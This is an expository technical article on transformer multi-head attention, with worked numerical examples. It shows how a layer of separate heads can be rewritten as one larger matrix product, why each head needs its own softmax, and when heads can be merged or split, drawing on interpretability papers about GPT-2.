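# Multi-head attention as a single head with larger matrices: what the equivalence explains and what it does not

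## What one attention head computes

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is the standard architecture for large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while the layers between them work on each token separately. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel on the same input, each with its own weights. Researchers who want to explain a trained model often study these heads one at a time and ask what each is for. But the whole layer can also be written as one product of larger matrices. This form makes some facts about the layer obvious and casts some doubt on whether the division into heads means anything.

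### Tokens and the residual stream

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because so much interpretability work uses it. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time. It has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads, and 124,439,808 parameters in total, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which describes retraining the model from random weights.

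An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector of 768 numbers. The vector for a word is the same wherever the word occurs, so apart from the position information GPT-2 adds at the start, it contains nothing about the surrounding text. The model needs information from that text to predict the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). After "cabinet", it should predict "are" rather than "is" because "keys", three words back, is plural. Attention heads bring this information forward to the position where the model makes its prediction.

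The network keeps a running vector for every token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

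GPT-2's layers read a normalised copy of the stream, in which each token's vector has been shifted and rescaled. Elhage and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their equations because everything in it except one scaling factor per token can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The formulas below leave it out too.

For a text of n tokens, the n vectors form the rows of an n × 768 matrix X. Elhage and colleagues, among others, make the tokens columns instead, which reverses the order of every matrix product.

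### One head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each turn a token's 768 numbers into 64 numbers. The results are the token's query, its key and its value. The query represents the token as the one the head is currently updating, the key represents it as a candidate to draw from, and the value is the content it supplies if the head does draw from it. The fourth matrix, W_O, turns 64 numbers back into 768 so that the result fits the residual stream. The number 64 is the head width. (Queries and keys must have the same width as each other. Values could have a different one, though in GPT-2 they don't.)

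With the constant bias terms left out, the whole computation is this:

```
Q = X W_Q     K = X W_K     V = X W_V          each n × 64
S = Q K^T / √64, with later tokens masked      n × n
A = softmax of each row of S                   n × n
output = A V W_O                               n × 768
```

The second line scores every pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other token's key. The head then divides each score by 8, the square root of the width. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients are tiny, which would slow training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance equal to the width.

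GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, so a token must not draw on tokens that come after it. The mask sets the attention scores for those later tokens to minus infinity.

Softmax turns each row of scores into nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results in that row. Suppose the third token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first token, the second token and itself. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Masked scores get a weight of exactly zero. The full table of weights is the attention pattern, A. Row i shows how much token i draws from each token up to and including itself.

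Next the head takes the weighted sum of the values. If the three values in the example were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sum for the third token would be (0.755, 0.335). In GPT-2 small the sum has 64 numbers, which W_O expands to 768. The layer adds those 768 numbers to the third token's residual stream.

Because every row of A sums to 1, a head cannot give every token zero weight. Franco and Crovella (2024) note in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that when a token needs no meaningful change, heads normally put their weight on the first token of the text. A strong weight on the first token may therefore mean that the head is idle, and Franco and Crovella exclude such cases from their analysis.

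### Rank, and the QK and OV matrices

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A 768 × 768 matrix can have a rank as high as 768, but if it is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix, its rank is at most 64. Multiplying a vector by this product first reduces the vector to 64 numbers, and the output depends only on those numbers.

Two such products occur in every head. Substituting the formulas for Q and K into the scores gives

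```
S = X (W_Q W_K^T) X^T / √64
```

and the product in brackets is the QK matrix. It takes the residual vectors of two tokens and returns one number, so it determines where the head attends. Substituting for V in the output gives

```
output = A X (W_V W_O)
```

where the bracket is the OV matrix. It determines which part of an attended token's vector the head reads and what it writes as a result. Both matrices are 768 × 768, and the head width caps both ranks at 64. A head in GPT-2 small can therefore read and write at most a twelfth of the residual stream's dimensions. The share is smaller in many other models. *Flag Varieties* (2026) lists Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with 32 heads per layer, also of width 64, in a stream of 2,048.

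These products are used to analyze a model rather than to run it, since the QK matrix has 589,824 entries while W_Q and W_K together have only 98,304. They are useful for analysis because queries, keys and values are partly arbitrary, and the products are not affected by that arbitrariness. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R, replacing W_V with W_V R and W_O with R⁻¹ W_O changes the value vectors but leaves the OV matrix and the head's output the same. A similar substitution works for queries and keys. There is therefore little point in asking what a single entry of a value vector stands for.

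GPT-2 also adds constant bias terms to its queries and keys. Franco and Crovella absorbed them by appending a 1 to each token's vector and adding one row and one column to the QK matrix, whose rank still cannot exceed 64. They then measured how much of that rank a head uses at any one moment. The singular value decomposition splits the QK matrix into 64 pieces of rank 1, each of which compares one direction in the first token's vector with one direction in the second's. Franco and Crovella ran GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences containing two names. In one, Mary and John have gone to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They set aside the pieces whose contributions cancelled out or lowered the score. Typically 20 or fewer pieces remained, and often only two or three. They looked only at cases where a head put more than half its weight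 on a single token, so the figures may not hold for heads that spread their attention widely.

The cap of 64 does not apply to the attention pattern A, because softmax is nonlinear and does not preserve rank. With a left-to-right mask, A has zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it, so it has full rank. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore has a pattern of rank 1,000, at least in exact arithmetic. This holds even when the QK matrix is all zeros and each token simply averages over everything up to itself. In *Paying Attention to Facts*, Wong (2025) builds a toy head whose QK matrix has rank 1 but whose attention weights over all possible inputs form a three-way table of rank 4. Setting the QK matrix to zero would leave those weights unchanged. Wong compares the QK matrix to a look-up table that fills in the pattern, whereas the OV matrix acts linearly on the way to the output. Wong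 concludes that the width of the values matters more than the width of the queries and keys for storing facts in an attention layer.

The split between where a head attends and what it writes also limits the head. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending to "keep" from both "in" and "at". The OV matrix acts only on the vector for "keep", so it promotes the same next words in both cases. The head therefore also raises the odds of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found this example in models with a single attention layer, where they often saw such errors. Two heads could avoid the mistake if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at".

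### Frozen patterns

In the formula A X (W_V W_O), the attention pattern A multiplies X from the left, so it mixes the rows of X, which are tokens. The OV matrix W_V W_O multiplies from the right, so it applies the same transformation to every token's vector. Mixing the tokens and then transforming the mixture gives the same result as transforming every token and then mixing.

This function is nonlinear in X because A also depends on X. X appears twice in the scores and once more as content. Doubling X multiplies every score by four, which sharpens the attention pattern, so the output does not simply double.

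Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. With the patterns frozen, A is a constant table and the attention layer is linear in its input, so adding two inputs adds their outputs. In a model made only of attention layers, the path from tokens to predictions also becomes linear, again leaving normalisation aside. GPT-2 also has feed-forward layers, which apply a non-linear function to each token, so the network as a whole remains non-linear even when freezing the patterns makes its attention layers linear.

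Frozen attention patterns apply only to the text that produced them. If "keys" were changed to "key" in the earlier sentence, the scores would change and the real model would compute a different A. Freezing the patterns therefore helps explain what information the heads moved, given where they attended, but not why they attended there. That depends on the QK matrices, which drop out of the calculation once the patterns are fixed.

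### Several heads in one layer

Vaswani and colleagues define multi-head attention as follows:

```
MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(head_1, ..., head_h) W^O
head_i = Attention(Q W_i^Q, K W_i^K, V W_i^V)
```

Here h is the number of heads, and Attention stands for the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum. Q, K and V are the inputs before any projection. In a model like GPT-2, all three are the same matrix X, and each head_i is an n × 64 matrix. Concatenation places the 12 head matrices side by side to form an n × 768 matrix, which is then multiplied by the 768 × 768 matrix W^O. In this definition, a "head" does not include the output matrix. The smaller W_O of the previous pages consists of the 64 rows of W^O that multiply one head's columns, and splitting W^O into these groups of rows turns the formula into a sum over heads.

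The original model had 8 heads of width 64 in a stream of width 512. Vaswani and colleagues chose the head width by dividing the stream's width by the number of heads, so the layer takes about as much computation as one full-width head. They argued for several heads because a single head has to average. It has one set of attention weights per token, so if a token needs different information from the previous word and the subject of the sentence, the head mixes the two tokens' values in one fixed proportion. Separate heads can draw on different positions and read different information from each.

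GPT-2 small has 144 heads across its 12 layers, and much research treats heads as the basic units of a model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a widely used study of the "Mary and John" sentences, sorts 26 of these heads into seven classes by function. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the common practice of representing a model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, then looking for the small subnetwork behind a given behaviour. However, Luger, Kamath and colleagues say in *HeadVis* (2026) that they study heads only "as a stand-in", because the true elementary operations of attention are still unknown. One head they examined, in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, does three unrelated things. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins up long words that the tokeniser has split, and attends from one line break to an earlier one.

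The 2017 formula for multi-head attention concatenates the outputs of all the heads and multiplies the result by one matrix, so later layers receive only the total. If this is one large computation, the formula doesn't settle in what sense there are separate heads to interpret.

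## A two-head layer written as one large matrix product

Placing the heads' results side by side and multiplying them by one matrix is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products. Let H be the number of heads, h the index of one head, d the width of the residual stream and d_v the width of a head's values. In GPT-2 small, H = 12, d = 768 and d_v = 64.

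### Concatenation is a sum

Write V_h for the values of head h, so that V_h = X W_V^h, an n × d_v matrix. The layer computes

```
output = [A_1 V_1   A_2 V_2   ...   A_H V_H]  W^O
                    n × H·d_v               H·d_v × d
```

Each entry of a matrix product pairs the columns of the left matrix with the rows of the right one and adds up the results. The first d_v columns on the left come from head 1, and they meet only the first d_v rows of W^O. The next d_v columns come from head 2 and meet only the next d_v rows. So cut W^O horizontally into H blocks, W_O^1 to W_O^H, each d_v × d. Grouping the sum by block gives

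```
output = A_1 V_1 W_O^1 + A_2 V_2 W_O^2 + ... + A_H V_H W_O^H
       = sum over h of  A_h X W_V^h W_O^h
```

The equivalence is exact, however the heads compute their attention patterns. The numbers from head 1 are never multiplied by the output weights of head 2. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, finds the equivalence surprising at first, because in an ordinary matrix product everything on the left seems to interact with everything on the right.

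We can work through both routes by hand with a small layer. The stream has width 2, and each of the two heads has width 1. The two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), and we compute the output for the second token, which can attend to both.

```
          attention pattern    W_V         W_O
head 1       (0.9, 0.1)      (1, 0)^T    (1, 0)
head 2       (0.2, 0.8)      (0, 1)^T    (0, 1)
```

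Head 1 copies the first coordinate. Its values for the two tokens are 1 and 0, so its weighted sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Head 2 copies the second coordinate. Its values are 0 and 2, so its weighted sum is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Concatenating the two sums gives (0.9, 1.6). The stacked W^O has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is the identity matrix and the output is also (0.9, 1.6). Multiplying each head's sum by its own row of W^O and adding the results gives the same output: 0.9 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0) + (0, 1.6) = (0.9, 1.6).

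The two heads write to different coordinates here, so each head's contribution is easy to see. Usually the coordinates overlap. If the output row of head 2 were (1, 1), the layer would return (2.5, 1.6), and the 2.5 would be the sum of 0.9 from head 1 and 1.6 from head 2.

### The block-structured form

The sum can go back into a single product if the matrices are large enough. Put the attention patterns side by side, and put the values into a block-diagonal matrix, with one block per head and zeros everywhere else:

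```
output = [A_1  A_2 ... A_H]  ·  diag(V_1, V_2, ..., V_H)  ·  W^O
              n × H·n               H·n × H·d_v            H·d_v × d
```

For the second token in the example, with only its own row of each pattern, this becomes

```
                        | 1  0 |
                        | 0  0 |     | 1  0 |
[0.9  0.1  0.2  0.8] ·  | 0  0 |  ·  | 0  1 |   =   [0.9  1.6]
                        | 0  2 |
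```

The upper two rows of the middle matrix hold head 1's values in the first column, and the lower two rows hold head 2's values in the second column. The zeros elsewhere ensure that each head's weights apply only to its own values. If head 2's values, 0 and 2, also appeared in the upper right corner, head 1's weights would apply to them too, and the second output would rise by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, to 1.8. These unwanted products of one head's weights and another head's values are called cross terms.

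For a text of 1,000 tokens in GPT-2 small, the wide pattern is 1,000 × 12,000 and the block-diagonal matrix is 12,000 × 768, with zeros in eleven twelfths of its entries. Nobody would run a model this way, since multiplying by the full matrix takes 12 times as much computation as handling the heads one by one, but the form is useful for proofs. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, use it to study layers with random weights, after subtracting 1/n from every attention weight. The form lets them treat the patterns of all the heads as one object and the value and output weights as another.

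Some properties of the layer have to be studied for the layer as a whole because, unlike the heads' outputs, they don't simply add up. The singular values of the layer's output, which measure how strongly it varies in different directions, depend on products between different heads, so describing each head alone does not determine them. The same is true of the output's length. Two heads that each write a vector of length 1 can produce a total of length 2 if the vectors point the same way, or length 0 if they are opposite.

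Hayase and Karakida also write the attention scores of all the heads as one product. With queries and keys of width d_k, and S_h for the scores of head h,

```
[Q_1 ... Q_H]  ·  diag(K_1, ..., K_H)^T / √d_k   =   [S_1 ... S_H]
  n × H·d_k            H·d_k × H·n                     n × H·n
```

The values and the scores can each be written as one large matrix product. The layer differs from a single head in the softmax between these two steps, which it applies to each head's scores separately.

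### Each head needs its own softmax

The weights of one head sum to 1 for each token. The wide row in the example, (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8), sums to 2, so a single softmax cannot produce it. With H heads, the wide row would sum to H.

Scores that give the patterns in the example are (ln 9, 0) for head 1 and (0, ln 4) for head 2. The exponentials are 9 and 1 for head 1, with a total of 10, and 1 and 4 for head 2, with a total of 5. Dividing each pair by its own total gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). A joint softmax over all four scores divides by 15 instead:

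```
separate:   9/10   1/10   1/5    4/5     output (0.9, 1.6)
joint:      9/15   1/15   1/15   4/15    output (0.6, 0.533)
```

The joint version preserves the proportions within each head and scales the heads themselves, head 1 by 10/15 and head 2 by 5/15.

This scaling is correct when a program has divided one head's keys and values into chunks and needs to merge the results. The documentation of xFormers, Meta's library of fast attention routines, describes a function that does this. It takes a weighted average of the chunks' results, where each weight is the chunk's total of exponentials divided by the sum of all the totals. In the example, this formula weights 0.9 by 10/15 and 1.6 by 5/15, because it treats the two heads as one head attending to two parts of a longer text.

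Larger output weights cannot correct the joint softmax for every token. Multiplying head 1 by 1.5 and head 2 by 3 would restore (0.9, 1.6) for this token. But if another token has scores (0, 0) in head 1 and the same scores as before in head 2, the exponentiated scores total 2 and 5, and the necessary factors are 3.5 and 1.4. W^O is the same for every token, so it cannot supply both sets of factors. With a joint softmax, raising a token's scores in head 1 also reduces head 2's contribution, whereas in a real multi-head layer head 2 is unaffected.

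Subtracting ln 10 from head 1's scores and ln 5 from head 2's before the joint softmax would make the totals equal. The softmax would then give half of each correct weight, and doubling the output would compensate. But finding 10 and 5 requires summing each head's exponentials separately, which the joint softmax was supposed to avoid.

The same distinction comes up in a quite different description of attention. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, derive a multi-head layer as one step of gradient descent on an energy function. The energy contains, for each head, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the tokens, and these logarithms are added over the heads. The gradient of such a logarithm is a softmax-weighted average, so each head gets its own softmax. Had the function taken one logarithm of a sum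 over all heads and tokens together, its gradient would have contained the joint softmax. (The derivation covers only a restricted layer, in which each head uses the same matrix for keys and values and another shared matrix for queries and outputs.)

### One softmax over copies of the tokens

A single softmax can reproduce the layer exactly if it has more rows. Each token gets one copy per head, each copy attends only to copies that belong to the same head, and the outputs of each token's copies are summed.

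A single head has only one query matrix, so the copies must differ in some way that makes the same matrix treat them differently. Give each copy a vector of width H·d, divided into H slots. The copy for head h carries the token's ordinary vector in slot h and zeros in the others. Stacking all the copies for head 1, then all the copies for head 2, and so on, produces a block-diagonal matrix with X in every block. The weights of the large head follow:

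```
copies     X~   = diag(X, ..., X)              H·n × H·d
queries    W~_Q = W_Q^1 on top of ... W_Q^H    H·d × d_k
keys       W~_K = W_K^1 on top of ... W_K^H    H·d × d_k
values     W~_V = diag(W_V^1, ..., W_V^H)      H·d × H·d_v
output     W^O, unchanged                      H·d_v × d
```

Only the h-th part of W~_Q acts on a copy with its content in slot h, so the copy's query is the one head h would have computed. The same is true of its key. The table of scores is H·n × H·n. A mask sets a score to minus infinity if its query and key come from different heads or if the key comes from a later token. An ordinary row-wise softmax then gives a block-diagonal matrix of attention patterns, diag(A_1, ..., A_H). Multiplying by the values and by W^O yields an output A_h X W_V^h W_O^h for each group of copies. The last step adds the outputs of the H groups.

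In the example there are four copies, two of each token. The second token now has two rows of its own:

```
                           scores             weights               writes
copy for head 1     (ln 9, 0, -∞, -∞)    (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0)      (0.9, 0)
copy for head 2     (-∞, -∞, 0, ln 4)    (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8)      (0, 1.6)

sum:   (0.9, 1.6)
```

Each row sums to 1, as a softmax requires, and the total weight of 2 comes from having two rows.

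This counts as one head because it has one set of weight matrices and one softmax, but it differs from a normal transformer head. The sequence is H times as long, each input vector is H times as wide, and the values have width H·d_v instead of d_v. In GPT-2 small, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes 12,000 copies with 9,216 numbers each, and the value width rises from 64 to 768. The score table has 144 million entries, of which the mask removes 132 million, while the 12 separate heads have 12 million entries in total. The large head also adds the copies together at the end, which a normal head does not do.

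Software can avoid computing the masked scores. xFormers offers a block-diagonal mask under which the queries in each block attend only to keys in the same block. The documentation describes using it to process several texts of different lengths as one long sequence, and the code can skip the masked blocks without building the full table of scores. But a program that skips them is again computing H separate attention patterns.

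The mask changes what the layer can compute, as an architecture without it shows. *Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) replaces each token with P versions of itself inside every head. Each version's query, key and value are learned mixtures of the queries, keys and values, respectively, from all the heads. One standard softmax runs over the sequence, which is now P times as long, and the versions may attend to each other. A head can then have up to P² patterns between its sets of queries and keys, but its attention computation also grows by a factor of P².

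Duvvuri and colleagues prove that with two or more versions this layer can compute everything an ordinary multi-head layer can, plus some functions that an ordinary layer cannot. Their argument uses a text that repeats one token. All the scores in a row are then equal, so an ordinary head averages identical values and returns a linear function of the token's vector. Adding more separate heads keeps the output linear, because a sum of linear functions is linear. When versions can attend to each other, one version's key can have the opposite sign to another's. The weights then depend on the token even though the text repeats it throughout, and the output is a nonlinear function of the token's vector.

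They also trained models of 2.4 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on reasoning problems. The interleaved model solved 34.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 29.5% for ordinary attention over the full text. To keep the computation equal, four out of five interleaved layers attended only to a short window of recent text, so the two models differed in more than the mixing of heads. The windows alone probably don't explain the gain, since a model with ordinary heads and a similar schedule of windows scored 26.5%. On HumanEval, a programming test they ran before fine-tuning, interleaved attention scored 17.1% and ordinary attention 17.2%.

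Another construction uses more layers instead of copies. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) replaces a layer of H heads with H single-head layers and adds up their results. If the layers run one after another and head 1 adds its result to the stream immediately, head 2 reads an altered stream and computes different scores. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem in a proof for cross-attention, where the tokens of one text attend to those of another. It reserves a slot of width d_v for every head in each token's vector, and each layer writes its result only into its own slot. With this method, the 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small would become at least 144, and the vectors would be about twice as wide.

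### Why code keeps the heads stacked

Most implementations store all the heads' weights in a few large matrices. Modular's *Multi-head attention*, a guide to building GPT-2, follows the model's published structure, in which one matrix turns each token's 768 numbers into 2,304, the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads, and a 768 × 768 matrix is the output projection. nanoGPT, a compact program for training such models, uses the same two matrices, according to its documentation on Mintlify.

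Computing the output projection as one large product is faster because graphics processors handle one large multiplication more efficiently than many small ones. Twelve products with 64 × 768 matrices take 589,824 multiplications per token, the same number as one product with a 768 × 768 matrix. The single product also adds the heads' contributions together as it goes, so the program never has to store 12 separate vectors of 768 numbers for each token.

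Before the softmax, the program has to split the stack up again. *Transformer internals* describes how nanoGPT's successor splits the 2,304 numbers into queries, keys and values, then rearranges them so that the heads have their own dimension. The processor applies the same operations to each head without combining them, as it would with a batch of unrelated texts, so each head gets its own scores and softmax.

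McCormick points out that without this split, the queries of all the heads would be multiplied with the keys of all the heads. A dot product over the full 768 numbers is the sum of the 12 dot products over 64 numbers, so the result would be one table in which each score is the sum of the heads' scores. In the example, adding (ln 9, 0) and (0, ln 4) gives (ln 9, ln 4). Ignoring the division by the square root of the width, one softmax turns these into weights of 9/13 and 4/13. Both heads would have to use that pattern, and the output would be (0.692, 0.615). The stacked matrices would be the same as before, so the number of attention patterns depends on a rearranging step that has no weights and doesn't appear in the list of the model's matrices.

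Interpretability tools undo the stacking. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models, has a class called *HookedTransformer* that presents the output weights as a separate matrix for each head in each layer. For GPT-2 small, that means 144 matrices of 64 × 768. A running model normally computes only the sum of the heads' outputs, so computing each head's output separately is an option in *HookedTransformerConfig*. It is off by default because it uses a lot of memory on large models. Even for GPT-2 small, a full text of 1,024 tokens produces about 113 million numbers for the separate heads, compared with 9.4 million for the layer totals.

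### "Independent and additive"

Elhage and colleagues chose the sum over the concatenation because they wanted a form that is easy to understand. They grant that the stacked form, which programmers use, runs faster, but they argue that the fastest form will often not be the easiest for people to understand. Under the heading "Attention Heads are Independent and Additive", they describe a layer as several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream.

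The derivation proves that the heads' contributions add. The heads are also independent in the sense that, given the layer's input X, each can be computed without anything from the other heads in that layer. This independence does not extend to what the heads learn. They all read the same stream, and training adjusts them together to reduce one error, so what one head already supplies affects what is useful for another to learn.

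Elhage and colleagues write the prediction scores of a model with a single attention layer as the sum of a direct path from the token's own embedding and one path through each head. They claim that each term is "tractable to understand" and "can be reasoned about independently". Only the sum itself follows from the algebra. Whether a term is simple, or corresponds to a task a person would recognise, depends on what the model has learned.

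Even the size of a head's contribution is partly arbitrary. GPT-2 adds a constant bias to its values and another to the layer's output. Since each row of an attention pattern sums to 1, a constant added to a head's values is added in full to the head's output at every token, wherever the head attends. In the example, if we add 5 to both values of head 1, making them 6 and 5, and subtract 5 from the first coordinate of the layer's output, head 1 contributes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 instead of 0.9. The layer still returns (0.9, 1.6) for this token, and its outputs for all other tokens are also unchanged. Saying that a head contributed 5.9 units in some direction is therefore meaningful only relative to a baseline, such as the head's average over many texts. When two heads share an attention pattern, part of one head's OV matrix can also be moved to the other, and the two heads can be merged.

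A contribution can also be real but have little effect on the final prediction. Direct logit attribution, a common way of reading the sum, multiplies one head's output by the model's final matrix to see which next tokens that output favours. This assumes that the output is still there at the end, but later layers can cancel it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this. The LessWrong post *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* identifies specific components that write information for early layers to use, and later components that remove it. On prompts chosen with this in mind, direct attribution gives misleading results. If one head writes a vector and a later one writes its negative, the first appears to promote certain tokens and the second to suppress them, although the two vectors cancel before the final matrix is applied.

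## When two heads can be merged into one, and when they cannot

Two heads with the same attention pattern are equivalent to one wider head. If A is the shared pattern, and OV_1 and OV_2 are the heads' OV matrices, then

```
A X OV_1 + A X OV_2  =  A X (OV_1 + OV_2)
```

The right-hand side is the output of a single head. Its value matrix is the two original value matrices side by side, and its output matrix is the two original output matrices stacked. In GPT-2 small, the merged head's values would have width 128, because the sum of two matrices of rank 64 can have rank 128. A smaller width is enough if the two original heads read from or write to some of the same directions.

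Suppose both heads in the two-token example use the pattern (0.9, 0.1). Head 1 still writes 0.9 to the first coordinate, and head 2 now writes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the second. A single head that copies both coordinates gives 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0.9, 0.2), which is the same output.

Two heads may share a pattern on one text by coincidence. They share it on every text only if their QK matrices are equal. The softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row of scores, but a difference D between two QK matrices adds x_i D x_j^T to the score for token j, and that amount varies with x_j unless D is zero. (GPT-2's key biases are an exception. They add the same amount to every score in a row, so heads that differ only in their key biases have the same pattern.)

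### Splitting one head into several

The same identity also lets us split one head into two. For any matrix C, a head with OV matrix M equals the sum of two heads with OV matrices C and M − C, provided both keep the original QK matrix. A GPT-2 head of rank 64 can be split into two heads of width 32 or 64 heads of width 1, each in infinitely many ways. We could also add two heads with the same pattern and OV matrices C and −C, whose outputs would cancel on every text.

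The number of heads in a layer therefore depends partly on how we choose to split it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, study how to recover a layer's weights by feeding it chosen inputs, and they must first remove this ambiguity. They merge all heads with equal QK matrices by adding their outputs, and discard any group whose total is zero. They call the result the canonical representation, and its number of heads does not depend on the original split.

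### Patterns that are close but not equal

Trained heads rarely have exactly equal QK matrices, so in practice a merger usually introduces an error. Suppose we make head 2 use head 1's pattern. Head 1's contribution stays the same, and the output for token i changes by

```
error_i = sum over j of  (A_1[i,j] - A_2[i,j]) · x_j OV_2
```

Both rows of weights sum to 1, so the differences between them sum to 0. The change therefore moves a total weight δ from some tokens to others, where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences. The length of the error is at most δ times the largest distance between any two of the vectors x_j OV_2. A constant vector that head 2 adds for every token doesn't affect this bound.

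If head 2's pattern were (0.8, 0.2), merging it into head 1 would move 0.1 of the weight. Head 2's values are 0 and 2, so the error is at most 0.2. It is exactly 0.2, since head 2 should write 0.4 and the merged version writes 0.2. With the original pattern, (0.2, 0.8), merging moves 0.7 of the weight and the error is 1.4.

If the two heads' scores for a token never differ by more than ε, then δ is at most ε/2, so a difference of at most 0.1 in the scores moves at most 0.05 of the weight. The error also depends on how far apart head 2's vectors are. If they lie 100 apart, two heads whose patterns differ by 0.01 can still produce an error of length 1. Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that two heads are interchangeable, unless the OV matrices are also of moderate size.

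Giving both heads the average of their attention patterns produces an error of (A_2 − A_1) X (OV_1 − OV_2) / 2. The error is small if the heads are similar in either where they attend or what they write. However, a single QK matrix usually can't produce the average of two softmax patterns on more than one text.

### Joining heads with different patterns

For the original patterns, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), joining the heads' queries and keys adds their scores, as shown earlier. The merged head has weights of 9/13 and 4/13 and outputs (0.692, 0.615), while the two separate heads together output (0.9, 1.6).

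Adding the two heads' scores multiplies their weights. The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and dividing by their sum, 0.26, gives 9/13 and 4/13 again. The joined head therefore attends strongly to a token only if the product of the two heads' weights on it is large relative to the products for other tokens, and a near-zero weight in one head can suppress a token that the other head attends to. The real layer adds the heads' outputs, so a token can contribute through either head alone.

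Rescaling the output doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.3 and the second by 2.6 restores (0.9, 1.6) for this text. But if the first token changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) while the patterns stay fixed, the two heads output (0.9, 1.8) and the rescaled single head outputs (0.9, 3.4).

The softmax is not the only obstacle. Suppose a layer has no softmax and uses its raw scores as weights, as some forms of "linear attention" do. Writing S_1 and S_2 for the scores, the joined head computes

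```
(S_1 + S_2) X (OV_1 + OV_2)
    =  S_1 X OV_1  +  S_2 X OV_2      the two heads
     + S_1 X OV_2  +  S_2 X OV_1      cross terms
```

If the raw scores were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the joined weights would be (1.1, 0.9) and the output would be (1.1, 1.8). Each coordinate is too large by 0.2. The extra 0.2 in the first coordinate is head 2's weight of 0.2 on the first token multiplied by head 1's value of 1. In the second coordinate, it is head 1's weight of 0.1 on the second token multiplied by head 2's value of 2.

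### A rank argument for frozen patterns

These failures don't yet show that every single head would fail. For frozen patterns, a small table settles the question. It lists how much of each token's coordinates reaches the output for the second token:

```
              coordinate 1    coordinate 2
token 1           0.9             0.2
token 2           0.1             0.8
```

The determinant is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70, so the table has rank 2. A single head puts one weight a_j on token j, and its OV matrix passes on coordinate c with some factor b_c, so every entry of its table is a product a_j b_c. Such a table has rank 1 and determinant 0. With frozen patterns the layer is linear in the token vectors, so two versions that agree for all token vectors must have the same table. No single head can therefore reproduce this table, even if its values are as wide as the stream and its weights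 are negative or don't sum to 1.

For larger layers, the table has one row for each entry of the attention pattern and one column for each entry of the OV matrix. Each head contributes a table of rank 1. The sum for two heads has rank 2 unless their patterns are equal or one OV matrix is a multiple of the other. If two heads have different patterns but the same OV matrix, their sum on that text is

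```
A_1 X OV + A_2 X OV  =  ((A_1 + A_2) / 2)  X  (2 OV)
```

which one head with the average pattern would produce. So on a single text, two heads that copy the same information from different tokens do merge.

The rank also fails to determine which two heads a layer contains. This rewriting is exact:

```
A_1 X OV_1 + A_2 X OV_2
    =  ((A_1 + A_2) / 2)  X  (2 OV_1)   +   A_2  X  (OV_2 - OV_1)
```

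In the example, the new heads have the patterns (0.55, 0.45) and (0.2, 0.8). One writes (1.1, 0) and the other writes (−0.2, 1.6), which add up to (0.9, 1.6). Both patterns have positive weights that sum to 1, and the frozen layer gives us no reason to prefer the original pair of heads to this one. To tell the two pairs apart, we have to look at how the patterns change from one text to another.

### The independence theorem

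Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, designed networks that take another network's weights as input. They needed to know when two sets of weights compute the same function, and part of the answer is a theorem about heads. Suppose the heads of a layer have pairwise distinct QK matrices, with the division by the square root of the width folded in. If

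```
sum over h of  softmax(X QK_h X^T) X OV_h  =  0
```

for texts X of every length and with any real vectors as tokens, then every OV_h is zero. In other words, heads with different QK matrices can't cancel each other on all inputs.

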